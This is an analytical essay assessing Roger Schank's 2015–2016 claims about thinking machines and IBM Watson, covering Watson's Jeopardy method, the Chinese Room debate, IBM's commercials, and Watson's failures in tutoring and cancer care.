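# How Roger Schank's 2015–2016 claims about thinking machines and IBM Watson turned out

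## Who Schank was and what he claimed

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American computer scientist and psychologist, and a leading figure in artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s. He worked on getting computers to understand ordinary language. In 2015 and 2016, when he was working mostly on education, he published several short pieces arguing that machines could not think, that they would not start any time soon, and that IBM's advertising for its Watson system was fraudulent. He knew the field very well, but he had also made some bad forecasts about it.

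### Programs that read stories

Schank taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. He then moved to Northwestern to set up an institute for the study of learning with a $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting. He also co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science*.

Schank started from the view that people use words only to get at the ideas underneath them, so a program that understood a sentence would have to build the idea in some notation of its own. *In memoriam*, Lohr's 2023 New York Times obituary, describes that notation as a set of symbols for simple concepts such as people, places, events and causes. Schank built on it with "scripts", which are stock outlines of familiar situations. Teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh give the example of a subway script, with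 an origin station, train car and destination station. When a story leaves something out, the program fills the gap from the script.

His students turned this into working software, and Schank (1991) frankly describes its limits in *Where's the AI?*. SAM (1976) could summarize, paraphrase and translate newspaper stories and answer questions about them, but it was slow and could read only a few stories. FRUMP (1978) skimmed stories for the gist. It covered roughly fifty subject areas and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. The Defense Department office that had paid for FRUMP wanted to use it, so the lab hired people to add more knowledge by hand, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust. Its best-known mistake came from a headline saying that the Pope's death had shaken the Western Hemisphere, which FRUMP summarized as an earthquake. Schank later criticized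 Watson for this kind of error.

In 1981 Schank started a company called Cognitive Systems, and in 1984 he published a book called *The Cognitive Computer*. IBM later adopted the word "cognitive". Cognitive Systems' main success was ATRANS, a program that read bank messages about international money transfers. It took about thirty person-years to build, in addition to the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP, and it handled one very narrow subject.

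Cognitive Systems was also criticized for its sales claims. In a message-board post titled *Cognitive Systems*, Slocum (1982) describes a demonstration in Houston at which the company promised understanding of unrestricted English comparable to a human's, within the subject of the database. One slide listed the product's disadvantages as "None". When an audience member asked the presenters to misspell "scale", the program returned a question about which state's Bibb County they meant. This is one critic's account. After similar criticism the next year, Shwartz (1983) replied for the company in *Reply from Cognitive Systems* that the system in question handled queries about oil wells and that nobody had touted it as a general language system.

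Schank's other major contribution was case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by recalling a similar old one and adapting its solution. One of his doctoral students wrote CHEF, a program that invented recipes this way from whatever ingredients were on hand.

### Watson

Watson was a question-answering system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show in which contestants hear a clue and must reply with the question it answers. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, says in *Building the Watson Team* that the work took almost four years. Watson won its match on 14 January 2011, and the match aired a month later. It beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions, according to Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer*. The system combined language processing, text retrieval, machine learning, and knowledge representation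 and reasoning, according to the lecture summary in NSF's *Building Watson*. Schank later wrote that knowledge representation "does not exist at all in Watson". IBM had customers in mind before the match, and Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, listed health care, compliance and customer support among the uses. IBM's Watson business unit followed in 2014, according to KMWorld's *AI The issue is execution*. By October 2016, Leaf (2016), in *IBM Watson*, described a system used by thousands of companies in at least 20 industries. "Watson" in 2016 could therefore mean the quiz player, a range of business products, or the talking character in the television commercials, and Schank did not always distinguish between them.

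### The texts of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers, asked "What do you think about machines that think?" Schank's answer, *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), is the earliest text. It opens, "Machines cannot think. They are not going to think any time soon." Schank called worrying about them, regulating them or granting them civil rights "just plain silly". He divided AI into two methods, copying how humans think and doing very fast statistics, and complained that the second had taken over. His example was Watson's response to a *Jeopardy!* clue about the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won gold in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?", which was judged wrong because the oddity was Eyser's missing leg. Schank took this as proof that Watson had no idea what an oddity is. He also claimed, without giving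 evidence, that Watson "depends on Google".

He was equally critical of his own work. In the same answer, he described a program he was building to tell a user the right story at the right moment, drawing on thousands of videos that people had indexed by hand. He was happy to call it AI, but said it did not know what it was saying.

The rest of the material comes from his blog, Education Outrage. On 19 November 2015 he posted *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*. IBM had run a commercial in which Watson tells Bob Dylan that his songs are about time passing and love fading. Schank, who remembered the 1960s, thought anyone of that generation would have mentioned protest and the anti-war movement first. "Watson is a fraud", he wrote, but he allowed that crunching words might have value for some people. He objected to the advertisements and to IBM's statement that systems such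 as Watson "understand, reason and learn". He ended the post with a prediction that "AI winter is coming soon." An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest after promises fail, and Schank had run a conference panel warning of one as early as 1982.

*IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI*, published on Education Outrage on 17 January 2016, goes line by line through a commercial in which Watson offers to tailor a curriculum for a schoolteacher's pupils. Schank called every line nonsense, but conceded that Watson could probably give more maths problems to a student who had got some wrong.

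Four posts followed in May, the last of them Education Outrage's *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* (2016):

- On 3 May he argued that AI was nowhere near working. Face recognition could put a name to a photograph but could not tell you that a man looked frightening, and his wife's navigation system pronounced PGA Boulevard as "puggah".
- On 9 May he wrote that computers would not become creative "any time soon unless those who fund AI change their perspective".
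- On 15 May he took up a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech that had turned out to be a program. He thought it did no more than ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, and warned that AI was in danger of "disappearing again" under overblown publicity. Could anyone build a real AI mentor? "Sure", he wrote, but the work had stopped when the money did.
- On 31 May he objected to IBM's use of "cognitive", a word that to him meant human thinking, and feared it would put people off doing the research that was still needed.

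The series ends with *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud* (Education Outrage, 25 October 2016). Schank watched contestants name things someone might hide in a freezer, including "a dead body", and listed what they had to imagine in order to answer. He also recalled a demonstration for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which his Yale program read an item about an earthquake in Iran that it had read many times before and gave no sign of having seen it. He then switched his research to learning.

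People often date the attack on Watson to 2016, when six of the seven posts appeared, but the famous line is from November 2015. It has since reappeared under later dates. The economist Gary Smith quoted it in an interview with Mind Matters (2019), FinTech Futures reprinted the post without its original date as *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*, and Schank reissued it in February 2021 with a note on IBM's troubles in health care. Eponymous Pickle's *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) treated the reissued post as a new criticism.

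### His other forecasts

Schank's central claim is imprecise because "any time soon" has no date attached. A commentator who reposted one of Schank's later articles, in Top Trends' *Addressing the AI Hype*, sensibly advised asking "by when?" whenever someone says AI will or won't do something. Schank never gave a date for the 2015 claim, but other forecasts he had made give some idea of the span he had in mind.

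Schank's early predictions were far too hopeful. At a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could do what he had set out to do within a decade. "It's been ten years," he said. "I haven't done them." He added that fifty years might not be enough. He was more optimistic with reporters. In *AI?* (2008), Schank admits that through the 1970s and 1980s he always told them machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime, which seemed "a safe answer" because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong.

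In that 2008 piece he took it back, saying that AI in the traditional sense would not arrive in his lifetime, "nor in my grandson's lifetime". He still expected what he called specialized intelligences, such as a system with knowledge of every shipping accident in history and its cause. The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, quoted the forecast on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson said it was close to his own view when he left the field and standard among old-timers, who reasoned that AI needs a great many small innovations and knew roughly how slowly those accumulate.

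By 2014 he sounded more absolute. Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declares the whole idea dead and tells readers they "will never have a friendly household robot" capable of deep and meaningful conversation. He had recently judged the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, and needed about thirty seconds to tell the programs from the people.

Schank then softened his position again in a podcast interview that Emerj (2015) dates to 28 June 2015. The interviewer, Daniel Faggella, wrote it up in several articles. In *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI* (Faggella, 2015), Schank says of true AI, "I can't say it will happen in my lifetime anymore", and blames thirty years without funding. But in *The Call for a Storytelling Computer* (Faggella, 2015), he says that an intelligent teacher, able to hold a conversation and help you when you are in trouble, was possible "in the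 next 10 or 20 years if the money is there".

That is hard to reconcile with the "never" of the year before, which probably deserves less weight. The 2015 interview is the closest Schank came to a dated forecast. It suggests that a machine that converses and teaches would arrive sometime between 2025 and 2035, if somebody paid for the kind of research he favoured. His 2008 answer implies that machines as smart as people would take most of a century. So by "soon" he meant at least a decade and more likely several, and December 2026 still falls within the period he was talking about.

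### The claims

Schank's *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, published by FinTech Futures in September 2017, provides part of the test of his claims. It lists questions that he said any person could easily answer and no computer could answer well. One asks what a friend will eat if he turns down your dinner invitation because he has just ordered pizza. Schank declined to say that no computer would *ever* answer such questions well.

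Two of his claims need clarifying before anyone can check them. He described himself as a "fleshist", meaning that he would credit a person with thought for saying something but not a machine that said the same thing. On that view, no performance could show that a machine thinks. His charge of "fraud" concerns what IBM knew, which is harder to establish than whether its advertisements were false.

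| Claim | Where he made it | Time limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do not think and will not soon | Schank, Edge answer, 2015 | "Any time soon"; his other forecasts suggest decades | A machine that does what he said thinking requires, such as explaining why things happen and predicting the consequences of actions |
| Statistics over text will not get there | Schank, Edge answer, 2015; Education Outrage, May 2016 | None | A system trained mainly on patterns in text, with no hand-built knowledge representation, that copes with his own test cases |
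| Useful household robots are far off | Schank, Edge answer, 2015; Schank, 2014 | "Nowhere near close" in 2015; "never" in 2014 for one capable of deep conversation | Robots in ordinary homes that follow spoken instructions, learn from mistakes and don't break things |
| Fear, regulation and rights for machines are silly | Schank, Edge answer, 2015 | None | Serious harm from AI systems, or good evidence that it is likely; for rights, evidence that machines have needs of their own |
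| IBM's advertisements are false | Education Outrage, 19 November 2015; Education Outrage, 17 January 2016 | The time the advertisements ran | Watson products of that time that did what the advertisements described |
| An AI winter is coming soon | Education Outrage, 19 November 2015 | "Soon", with no date | Funding and interest that kept growing in the years after 2015 |

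## What Schank meant by thinking

In 2015 and 2016, Schank described thinking by listing things that people do and Watson did not, rather than giving a single definition. He added to the list from one text to the next.

### His criteria

In the Edge answer, Schank wrote that intelligence requires knowing why things happen and what emotions they stir up, and being able to predict what an action may lead to. On Education Outrage in November 2015, he added that reasoning requires goals, plans for reaching them, a grasp of what other people believe, and past experience to draw on, and that a point of view would help too. He gave the example of hearing that a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills. You think of suicide and hurry over to talk, although nobody has used the word. Schank thought Watson would miss the connection, because you need to know about people's lives to make it.

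In his May 2016 posts on Education Outrage, Schank wrote that a creative thinker forms hypotheses about something puzzling, imagines other explanations and then invents a new one. He thought this depended on boredom, and that nothing can be bored unless it would rather be doing something else. He also argued that people understand speech partly by guessing what the speaker is likely to say. When a man told him that speech recognition had made real progress, Schank replied in Hungarian, and the man couldn't pick out a single word.

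He had the same complaint about chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a therapist by spotting key words in what the user typed and fitting them into a stock reply. When a user complained of spending too much time with computers, it asked why they had mentioned computers. Schank knew this work at first hand, because the psychiatrist Ken Colby had hired him in 1968 to help with PARRY, a program meant to pass for a paranoid patient. In 2016 Schank claimed that "every chatbot" still ran on key words. He likened Georgia Tech's teaching assistant to ELIZA without giving details of how the assistant worked, and he seems to have relied on the press coverage. He made a better point about people, which was that a friend who hears your personal problem thinks about it or asks you more, rather than searching memory for a sentence that shares some of your words.

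Weizenbaum posed a test of this kind in 1976, when he doubted that a program built on Schank's theories could ever recognize "will you come to dinner with me this evening?" as an expression of a shy young man's longing for love. Forty years later, Schank said people should expect at least that level of understanding from an AI tutor.

The last criterion, learning, came from the demonstration with the Iranian earthquake story, which Schank described on Education Outrage in October 2016. His Yale lab showed the program to visitors from DARPA, using stories that the program had already read successfully. The visitors were impressed, but Schank got upset. A person would have complained about hearing the story again, or asked whether this was a new earthquake. The program couldn't, because reading the story had never changed it. Schank concluded that a program has to change after every experience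 to count as intelligent. He had already taken much the same view in 1991, when he admitted that by this standard "no one has actually done any AI at all".

Some of these criteria are too strict. Schank himself said that dogs have no opinion about ISIS and are still smarter than Watson, so intelligence can't depend on having a view of world affairs. A person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes and still reason well during it. Boredom and worry are hard to test for, since a machine might imitate them without having them. The most useful criteria are the ones anyone can check, such as explaining an event, predicting what will follow, or seeing why the sleeping pills matter.

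### The argument

Schank never set his argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Thinking requires an understanding of causes and feelings, goals, a grasp of other minds, and learning from experience.
2. Watson matches text and has none of these.
3. More computing of the same kind will not supply them.
4. So machines will not think any time soon.

The conclusion also depends on nobody building machines in some other way. Schank did say that very few people were still trying to copy how humans think, because the funding was gone.

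### The gymnast's leg

His main evidence for the second premise was the *Jeopardy!* clue about George Eyser. Eyser had lost a leg under a train, according to The Jeopardy! Fan, and competed on a wooden one. The American Scholar's *Going for Gold* recounts that he won six medals on a single day in October 1904. The clue about his "anatomical oddity" came from the category "Olympic Oddities".

Schank remembered a human opponent saying that Eyser was missing an arm, but Ken Jennings said a hand, according to Lieberman's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011). Watson then answered "leg", and nobody gave the correct response. Watson couldn't have been building on Jennings's "missing", because it took no account of what other players said. A few clues away, Watson answered "1920s" just after Jennings had wrongly answered "20s", as eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies*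 (2011) reported.

So Jennings understood what kind of answer the clue required but named the wrong body part. Watson's answer was the wrong kind, though it named the right part. Schank wrote that people "would have done fine" if the question had been what was weird about Eyser. That seems unlikely, since Jennings had understood the question and didn't know the fact.

To see where Watson went wrong, it helps to know how it reached an answer. Before the match IBM had loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and related text collected from the web. During play, as Ferrucci and colleagues describe it, Watson went through these steps:

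1. **Analysis.** It parsed the clue and looked for the word that named the type of answer. In a clue about a chess "maneuver", that word is "maneuver". In the Eyser clue it was presumably "oddity".
2. **Search.** It turned the clue into several queries and ran them over its stored text. One search covered only documents whose titles appeared in the clue, which would include any article called "George Eyser".
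3. **Candidates.** It pulled several hundred possible answers out of the results, using titles, names and the like.
4. **Filtering.** Quick, cheap scores cut these to about 100.
5. **Evidence.** It searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what came back.
6. **Choice.** It merged duplicates such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combined the scores using weights learned from old questions with known answers. This gave a ranking and an estimate of how likely the top answer was to be right. Watson buzzed only if that estimate was high enough.

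An early version of Watson took two hours per question on one processor. IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

*Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, reports that in a test on 3,344 new questions, the search included the right answer among its candidates 87% of the time. "Leg" probably did well because text about Eyser mentions his leg. The main evidence against it was that a leg is not an oddity, but this may not have lowered its score much. *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, by Welty, Murdock and colleagues, describes a method that treats a candidate's type as one more piece of evidence, so an answer of the wrong type can remain a candidate. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in 2010 that judging the type was a common source of serious errors.

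Ferrucci explained the mistake much as Schank did. eWeek quoted him as saying, "The computer wouldn't know that a missing leg is odder than anything else." Lieberman, an AI researcher at MIT, added that you have to know what is ordinary to recognize something as odd, and that you can't tell from a sentence in a database whether somebody wrote it down because it was true or because it was surprising.

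Schank was wrong about Google. The Computing Community Consortium (2011), in its account of a talk by Ferrucci, noted that Watson had no internet connection during the match because the human contestants had none. Watson searched its own stored text with two other search engines, Indri and Lucene. The comparison with Google is still reasonable. Lieberman suggested typing the clues into Google to see how hard Watson's task was, since both systems count words across huge amounts of text. Google would often return a page with the answer somewhere on it, but Watson had to pick out the answer.

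### Was it key-word matching?

Schank's description is about right for the search stage. Chu-Carroll and colleagues found that simple matching of key words and phrases worked better than more sophisticated methods for judging whether a passage from a relevant document fitted a clue. They also reported that translating ordinary language into a form a machine can reason with had proved too difficult to do reliably. Schank had spent much of his career on that translation. By 2010 Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues by looking them up in a database.

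Watson's scoring stage did more than count shared words. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and a passage saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. If you only count shared words, Ford and Nixon score almost the same. Another scorer compared the grammar and meaning of the two sentences and favoured Nixon because he was the one who received the pardon. Others used dates and geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817, which left Cervantes. These are modest pieces of knowledge representation, but Schank had said there was none. IBM also tested a system that used text search alone, and it was poor at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones.

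Watson could predict the consequences of some actions, but only in *Jeopardy!* strategy. When it chose how much to bet, it used statistical models of the players and the game to forecast how the wager would affect the final result. Schank's second premise mostly holds, because Watson lacked nearly everything on his list, though it did more than match key words.

### From Watson to every other machine

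The third premise is much weaker. The Eyser mistake is evidence about Watson, which IBM had assembled from more than 100 techniques for one kind of task. Schank's premise covers any system that relies on fast statistics, including ones nobody had built yet. He wrote that number crunching "can only get you so far", but that just restates the premise.

According to Schank, chess programmers began to imitate expert players after failing to beat people by sheer calculation. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, an answer to the same Edge question, gives the opposite account. He writes that by the 1970s computers were fast enough for brute-force search to overwhelm the programs that imitated people. Schank had pointed out in 1991 that you could buy a chess program in a toy store.

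Brooks, a roboticist, thought chess programs played brilliantly but weren't competent at chess in the way a person is, because they couldn't explain their moves or teach a pupil. He warned against inferring broad competence from one impressive performance. Inferring from one blunder that a whole method will fail is just as risky. Brooks also recalled that many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future.

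Schank had earlier been more careful, and in *Where's the AI?* he raised a doubt that is missing from his 2015 answer. He recalled a junior colleague at Yale in 1974 whose program could recognize the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with a stored pattern for each number. Schank decided that this was not AI because it wouldn't scale up to a full vocabulary, which would need hundreds of thousands of patterns. By 1991 that troubled him, because he could now imagine a computer that stored every English word and compared them all. He still wanted a theory of language understanding, but he admitted that "when the size gets big enough, this all ceases to matter".

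Lieberman's point about oddity suggests a better argument for the premise. If people mostly write down what is unusual, a machine might read any amount of text without learning what is ordinary. This argument would apply to far more than Watson, but it rests on a guess about what larger and better systems would learn, and the way to test that guess was to build them.

### Three claims in one

"Machines cannot think" covers three claims in Schank's writing, and each needs different evidence.

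- **The ability claim** is that machines can't do some particular thing, such as see why the sleeping pills matter. A machine that does it refutes the claim.
- **The method claim** is that statistics over text will never produce such abilities. To refute it you need a machine that has them, and you also need to know how its makers built it. A success that relied on hand-written knowledge would be no embarrassment to Schank.
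- **The fleshist claim** is that a machine isn't thinking whatever it says.

The fleshist claim rests on a remark Schank made on Education Outrage on 31 May 2016. After attributing thought to a person who speaks, he added that "if a machine said the same thing, I wouldn't think that". By that standard, no remark from a machine, however intelligent, would have thought behind it. Even if Watson had answered the Eyser clue by saying that the gymnast was missing a leg, a fleshist would have been no more willing to credit it with thought. Watson's mistakes are therefore irrelevant to the fleshist claim, although Schank spent most of his time on them.

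On 9 May, three weeks earlier, he had asked whether a computer could form hypotheses and invent explanations of its own, and answered, "Of course it could in principle." The two statements are compatible if creativity depends only on what a machine produces. But the same post treats creativity as the kind of thinking you do when you are bored and your mind wanders. On 15 May he listed, among the real questions of AI, how to get a computer to do what he was doing at that moment: "thinking, wondering, remembering, and composing". That is an odd goal for someone who believes a machine can't think. He probably used "thinking" more loosely when discussing research than when discussing philosophy.

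### The Chinese Room

The philosophical dispute went back to 1980, and Schank's own programs had helped to start it. The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used them as his example in an argument now known as the Chinese Room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, an English speaker who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He sends out correct answers by following the rules, so he seems to them to know Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

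The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that "Schank's computer understands nothing of any stories". Searle said that the details of the programs made no difference and that the argument would apply equally to ELIZA. Schank later used the comparison with ELIZA to belittle other people's programs.

Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind. The journal printed 27 commentaries with his article, and Schank contributed a two-page reply called "Understanding Searle". In his post of 31 May 2016, Schank recalled that Searle had visited his lab for a week and had talked more to the students than to him. Schank also wrote that he had never believed in strong AI. He wanted to build programs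 that worked the way people do, but he did not think the machines would know what they were doing.

That puts him on Searle's side of the main question. It is also a recollection from 36 years later, and it fits poorly with his company's sales talk, which by one critic's account had promised understanding comparable to a human's. Searle argued that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, which a program does not have merely by running. Schank gave no such argument and only reported how he would react to a talking machine.

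A common objection to Searle is that the system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, agreed that the man knows no Chinese, even if he carries out the whole procedure in his head. But McCarthy argued that the procedure could still understand Chinese if it met certain other conditions for understanding. He compared the man and the procedure to Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, who share one body.

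In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that we should grant that a computer is intelligent if it can pass for a human in a typed conversation. We judge other people in much the same way, by their behaviour, since we can't observe their thoughts. A fleshist has to explain why the same words count as evidence of thought when they come from a person but not when they come from a machine. The natural answer is that other people have brains like ours, and we know that we think. This is a good reason to be confident that other people think, but it doesn't show that machines can't, unless we also know that only something like a brain can think, which Schank never argued.

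ELIZA and PARRY pose a more practical problem for Turing's test. Weizenbaum was upset to find people confiding in ELIZA, which shows how little it takes to seem human in a short exchange. But that is a reason to set harder tests that a machine can pass or fail, such as the dinner invitation or the sleeping pills.

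## IBM's cognitive computing and what became of Watson

IBM wanted people to judge Watson by its practical results, not by whether it could pass for a human. John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of Watson and IBM's research laboratories, wrote in CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* that the real measures would be ones such as return on investment, cured diseases and saved lives. That is a fair standard for a commercial product, and Watson mostly fell short of it. Schank was largely right about IBM's advertising. He was only partly right about why Watson struggled, and the AI winter he predicted didn't come.

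### Two meanings of "cognitive"

Kelly defined cognitive systems as ones that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He described them as working with probabilities, whereas an ordinary program follows fixed rules to a definite answer, and as able to use documents, speech and images that don't fit neatly into a database. He denied that any of this made machines sentient or autonomous. His colleague Guru Banavar thought of systems like Watson as research assistants, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing.

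IBM used "cognitive" to describe what a system could do, whereas Schank reserved it for programs modelled on human thinking. The disagreement went beyond vocabulary because IBM did not always keep to Kelly's careful wording. In another paper, IBM said the cognitive era was "about thinking itself", and in campaign text reproduced by Open Culture (2015), it promised that everything digital could become cognitive and "in a sense" think.

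Kelly, IBM's head of research, also listed self-directed goals and common sense among the "uniquely human qualities" that people would bring to the partnership. Schank's definition made goals a condition of reasoning, so by that definition Kelly had admitted that Watson didn't reason.

### The Bob Dylan commercial

The Dylan commercial first aired in October 2015. IBM's revenues were falling, and *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue* (Vanian, 2015) reported that the company hoped Watson would help reverse the decline. In the transcript published by Aleteia (2015), Watson tells Dylan that it has read all his lyrics to improve its language skills and can read 800 million pages per second. When it names the two themes that annoyed Schank, Dylan replies, "That sounds about right." Watson says it has never known love, offers to sing, and starts to scat, and Dylan walks out.

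Schank objected that counting words can't tell you what a song is about. He pointed out on Education Outrage that "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, so a word counter would never connect it with either. This is a good point about language but a weaker criticism of Watson's answer. An IBM representative said Watson had analysed 320 songs, according to *IBM Watson's latest collaboration* in Becker's Hospital Review. The main themes of 320 songs are a different subject from why Dylan mattered in the 1960s. Time and lost love are a bland summary of his work, but not obviously wrong. According to a fan site that Schank himself quoted, Dylan had moved from protest to country and pop before returning to folk.

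The misleading part of the commercials is the conversation, which an advertising agency wrote. Viewers saw a machine that could banter, size up the person in front of it and joke at its own expense. IBM had said that the series was meant to help companies and software developers understand how Watson works, which weakens any defense that everybody knows commercials are scripted. Ann Rubin, the IBM vice president responsible for the campaign, told Adweek that it was "a point of view that IBM has" and that it ran through everything the company did. She also said that customers who embraced cognitive computing could "outthink cancer".

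### The schoolteacher commercial

In the January 2016 commercial, Watson greets a teacher called Ashley Bryant and tells her she has the hardest job in the world. It offers her advice drawn from other educators' knowledge and says it can tailor a curriculum to each child by cross-referencing aptitude, development and geography. When she interrupts to ask how to keep the children quiet, Watson replies, "There is no known solution."

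On Education Outrage, Schank asked how Watson would know who the person talking to it was, and why it would choose its particular remark out of everything it had read about teachers. When she says the hard job is why she has come, a good teacher would ask what the problem was, but Watson starts listing its own abilities. Schank also thought a curriculum should start from what a pupil wants to learn and finds difficult, and that geography seldom matters much. He was less convincing when he asked why Watson couldn't just look up "quiet", because the last line is plainly a joke.

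The offer to tailor a curriculum was the most serious claim in either commercial, because a school might have paid for it. IBM was working on something similar at the time, and the work was going badly.

### What Schank accused IBM of

Schank accused IBM of false advertising, but he did not say that Watson was useless. Besides the extra maths problems, he mentioned a company that used it to turn Wikipedia pages into tests. On Education Outrage, he asked whether searching millions of pages could help in health care and answered, "Probably." He did not predict in these posts that the business would fail. If anything, he feared that other researchers would assume IBM owned the field and give up competing with it.

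"Fraud" implies that IBM knew its claims were false, and there is some evidence that it had reason to know. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, reports that the scientist who led the project warned colleagues about overpromising soon after the quiz victory, even as IBM was advertising Watson's future in health care, finance, law and academia. But IBM then invested billions of dollars in Watson, which executives would hardly have done if they believed the product was a sham. They more likely believed that the machine in the commercials was a few years away, and advertised it as though it already existed. The advertising was therefore false, but this isn't enough to establish fraud.

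### The tutor

*A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) gives the fullest account of IBM's work on tutoring. IBM told Satya Nitta, a researcher who had started out working on chips, to do something with Watson in education. He spent a year reading about how people learn, then proposed an automated tutor for any child with a laptop. He warned his bosses that it would take 25 years. They gave him more than $100 million and 130 technologists, including 30 to 40 with doctorates, in laboratories on four continents. Sesame Workshop, one of the partners, imagined a talking Elmo doll that would assess children's skills through short conversations. Pearson, the publisher, promised that college students would soon "dialogue with Watson in real time".

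Nitta's team asked pupils to answer in their own words, without multiple-choice options. Some typed only "IDK" ("I don't know"), and others gave shorter and shorter answers. The team found little or no effect on learning, and the project had essentially ended by 2017.

Nitta and Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on Pearson's side for more than a year, explain the failure differently. DiCerbo says Watson did well for a couple of questions, but when a student then asked something unexpected, it had no answer or gave one that made no sense. About 20 of her colleagues had trained it on thousands of student answers to textbook questions, and she never saw a version she thought would work. Schank had described almost exactly this kind of system, one that could match what it had stored but couldn't work out what the student needed.

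Nitta blames a lack of engagement. He thinks children learn from people because humans evolved to, and that a "soulless bot" can't hold their attention for long. He also mentions that good teaching depends on following how a student's thinking changes, and Schank would have agreed. But a child who doesn't care to answer a machine might not answer a more intelligent one either. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist quoted by Toppo, says the use of most educational technology drops off as the novelty fades. Schank's explanation therefore accounts for the part of the failure that DiCerbo saw, but probably not for everything Nitta saw.

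### Cancer care

Watson's best-known medical failure was at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which began working with IBM in 2012. Their system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to go through the records of lung cancer and leukemia patients, suggest treatments and find suitable clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). IBM withdrew its support in September 2016. The hospital had spent $62.1 million, and auditors found that it had skirted the university system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017).

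The auditors complained mainly about management, though people often cite the audit as proof that Watson didn't work. Science-Based Medicine describes fees set just below the level that required board approval and a project leader who never got approval from the hospital's IT department. The system had met its early goals and impressed some of the doctors.

Watson for Oncology, a separate product, is better evidence. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals around the world. A doctor supplied a patient's details and Watson recommended treatments. Researchers then checked how often it agreed with local specialists. Science-Based Medicine collects the results of three studies, along with the Danish hospital's own estimate:

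| Hospital | Cancer | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Lung | 96% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Rectal | 93% |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Colon | 81% |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | Several types | 83% |
| Gachon, Incheon | High-risk colon | 73% |
| Gachon, Incheon | Gastric | 43% |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | Not specified | About 33% |

In *The Shaming of Watson* (2018), Selanikio defended the product, calling the results "undeniably promising" and some of the press criticism silly. The Bangalore figures are respectable, but they measure how often Watson recommended what the doctors would have done anyway, not whether patients lived longer. In one Florida case, Watson proposed a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said the journal articles it supplied were helpful and made him more confident. Schank had thought roughly this kind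 of help from searching text was likely.

Watson's training explains the low figures, though Schank gave a different explanation. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT reprinted in Scientific American, reports that Watson's recommendations came "exclusively" from training by human overseers. A couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital had trained it on their own preferences. The Danish doctors thought it relied too heavily on American studies. In South Korea, the breast cancer treatment it recommended most often wasn't covered by national health insurance.

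In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect", and that IBM had trained Watson on a small number of invented patients. This is a serious failure, but it looks more like the old problem with hand-built knowledge, which Schank's own laboratory had run into with FRUMP, than a failure of key-word matching.

Schank's diagnosis fits better where Watson had to read. In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, Strickland (2019) found that Watson often struggled to make sense of medical text. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told her that such systems couldn't handle ambiguity and missed subtle clues a doctor would notice, but that they could be useful without full understanding. IBM representatives admitted that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought".

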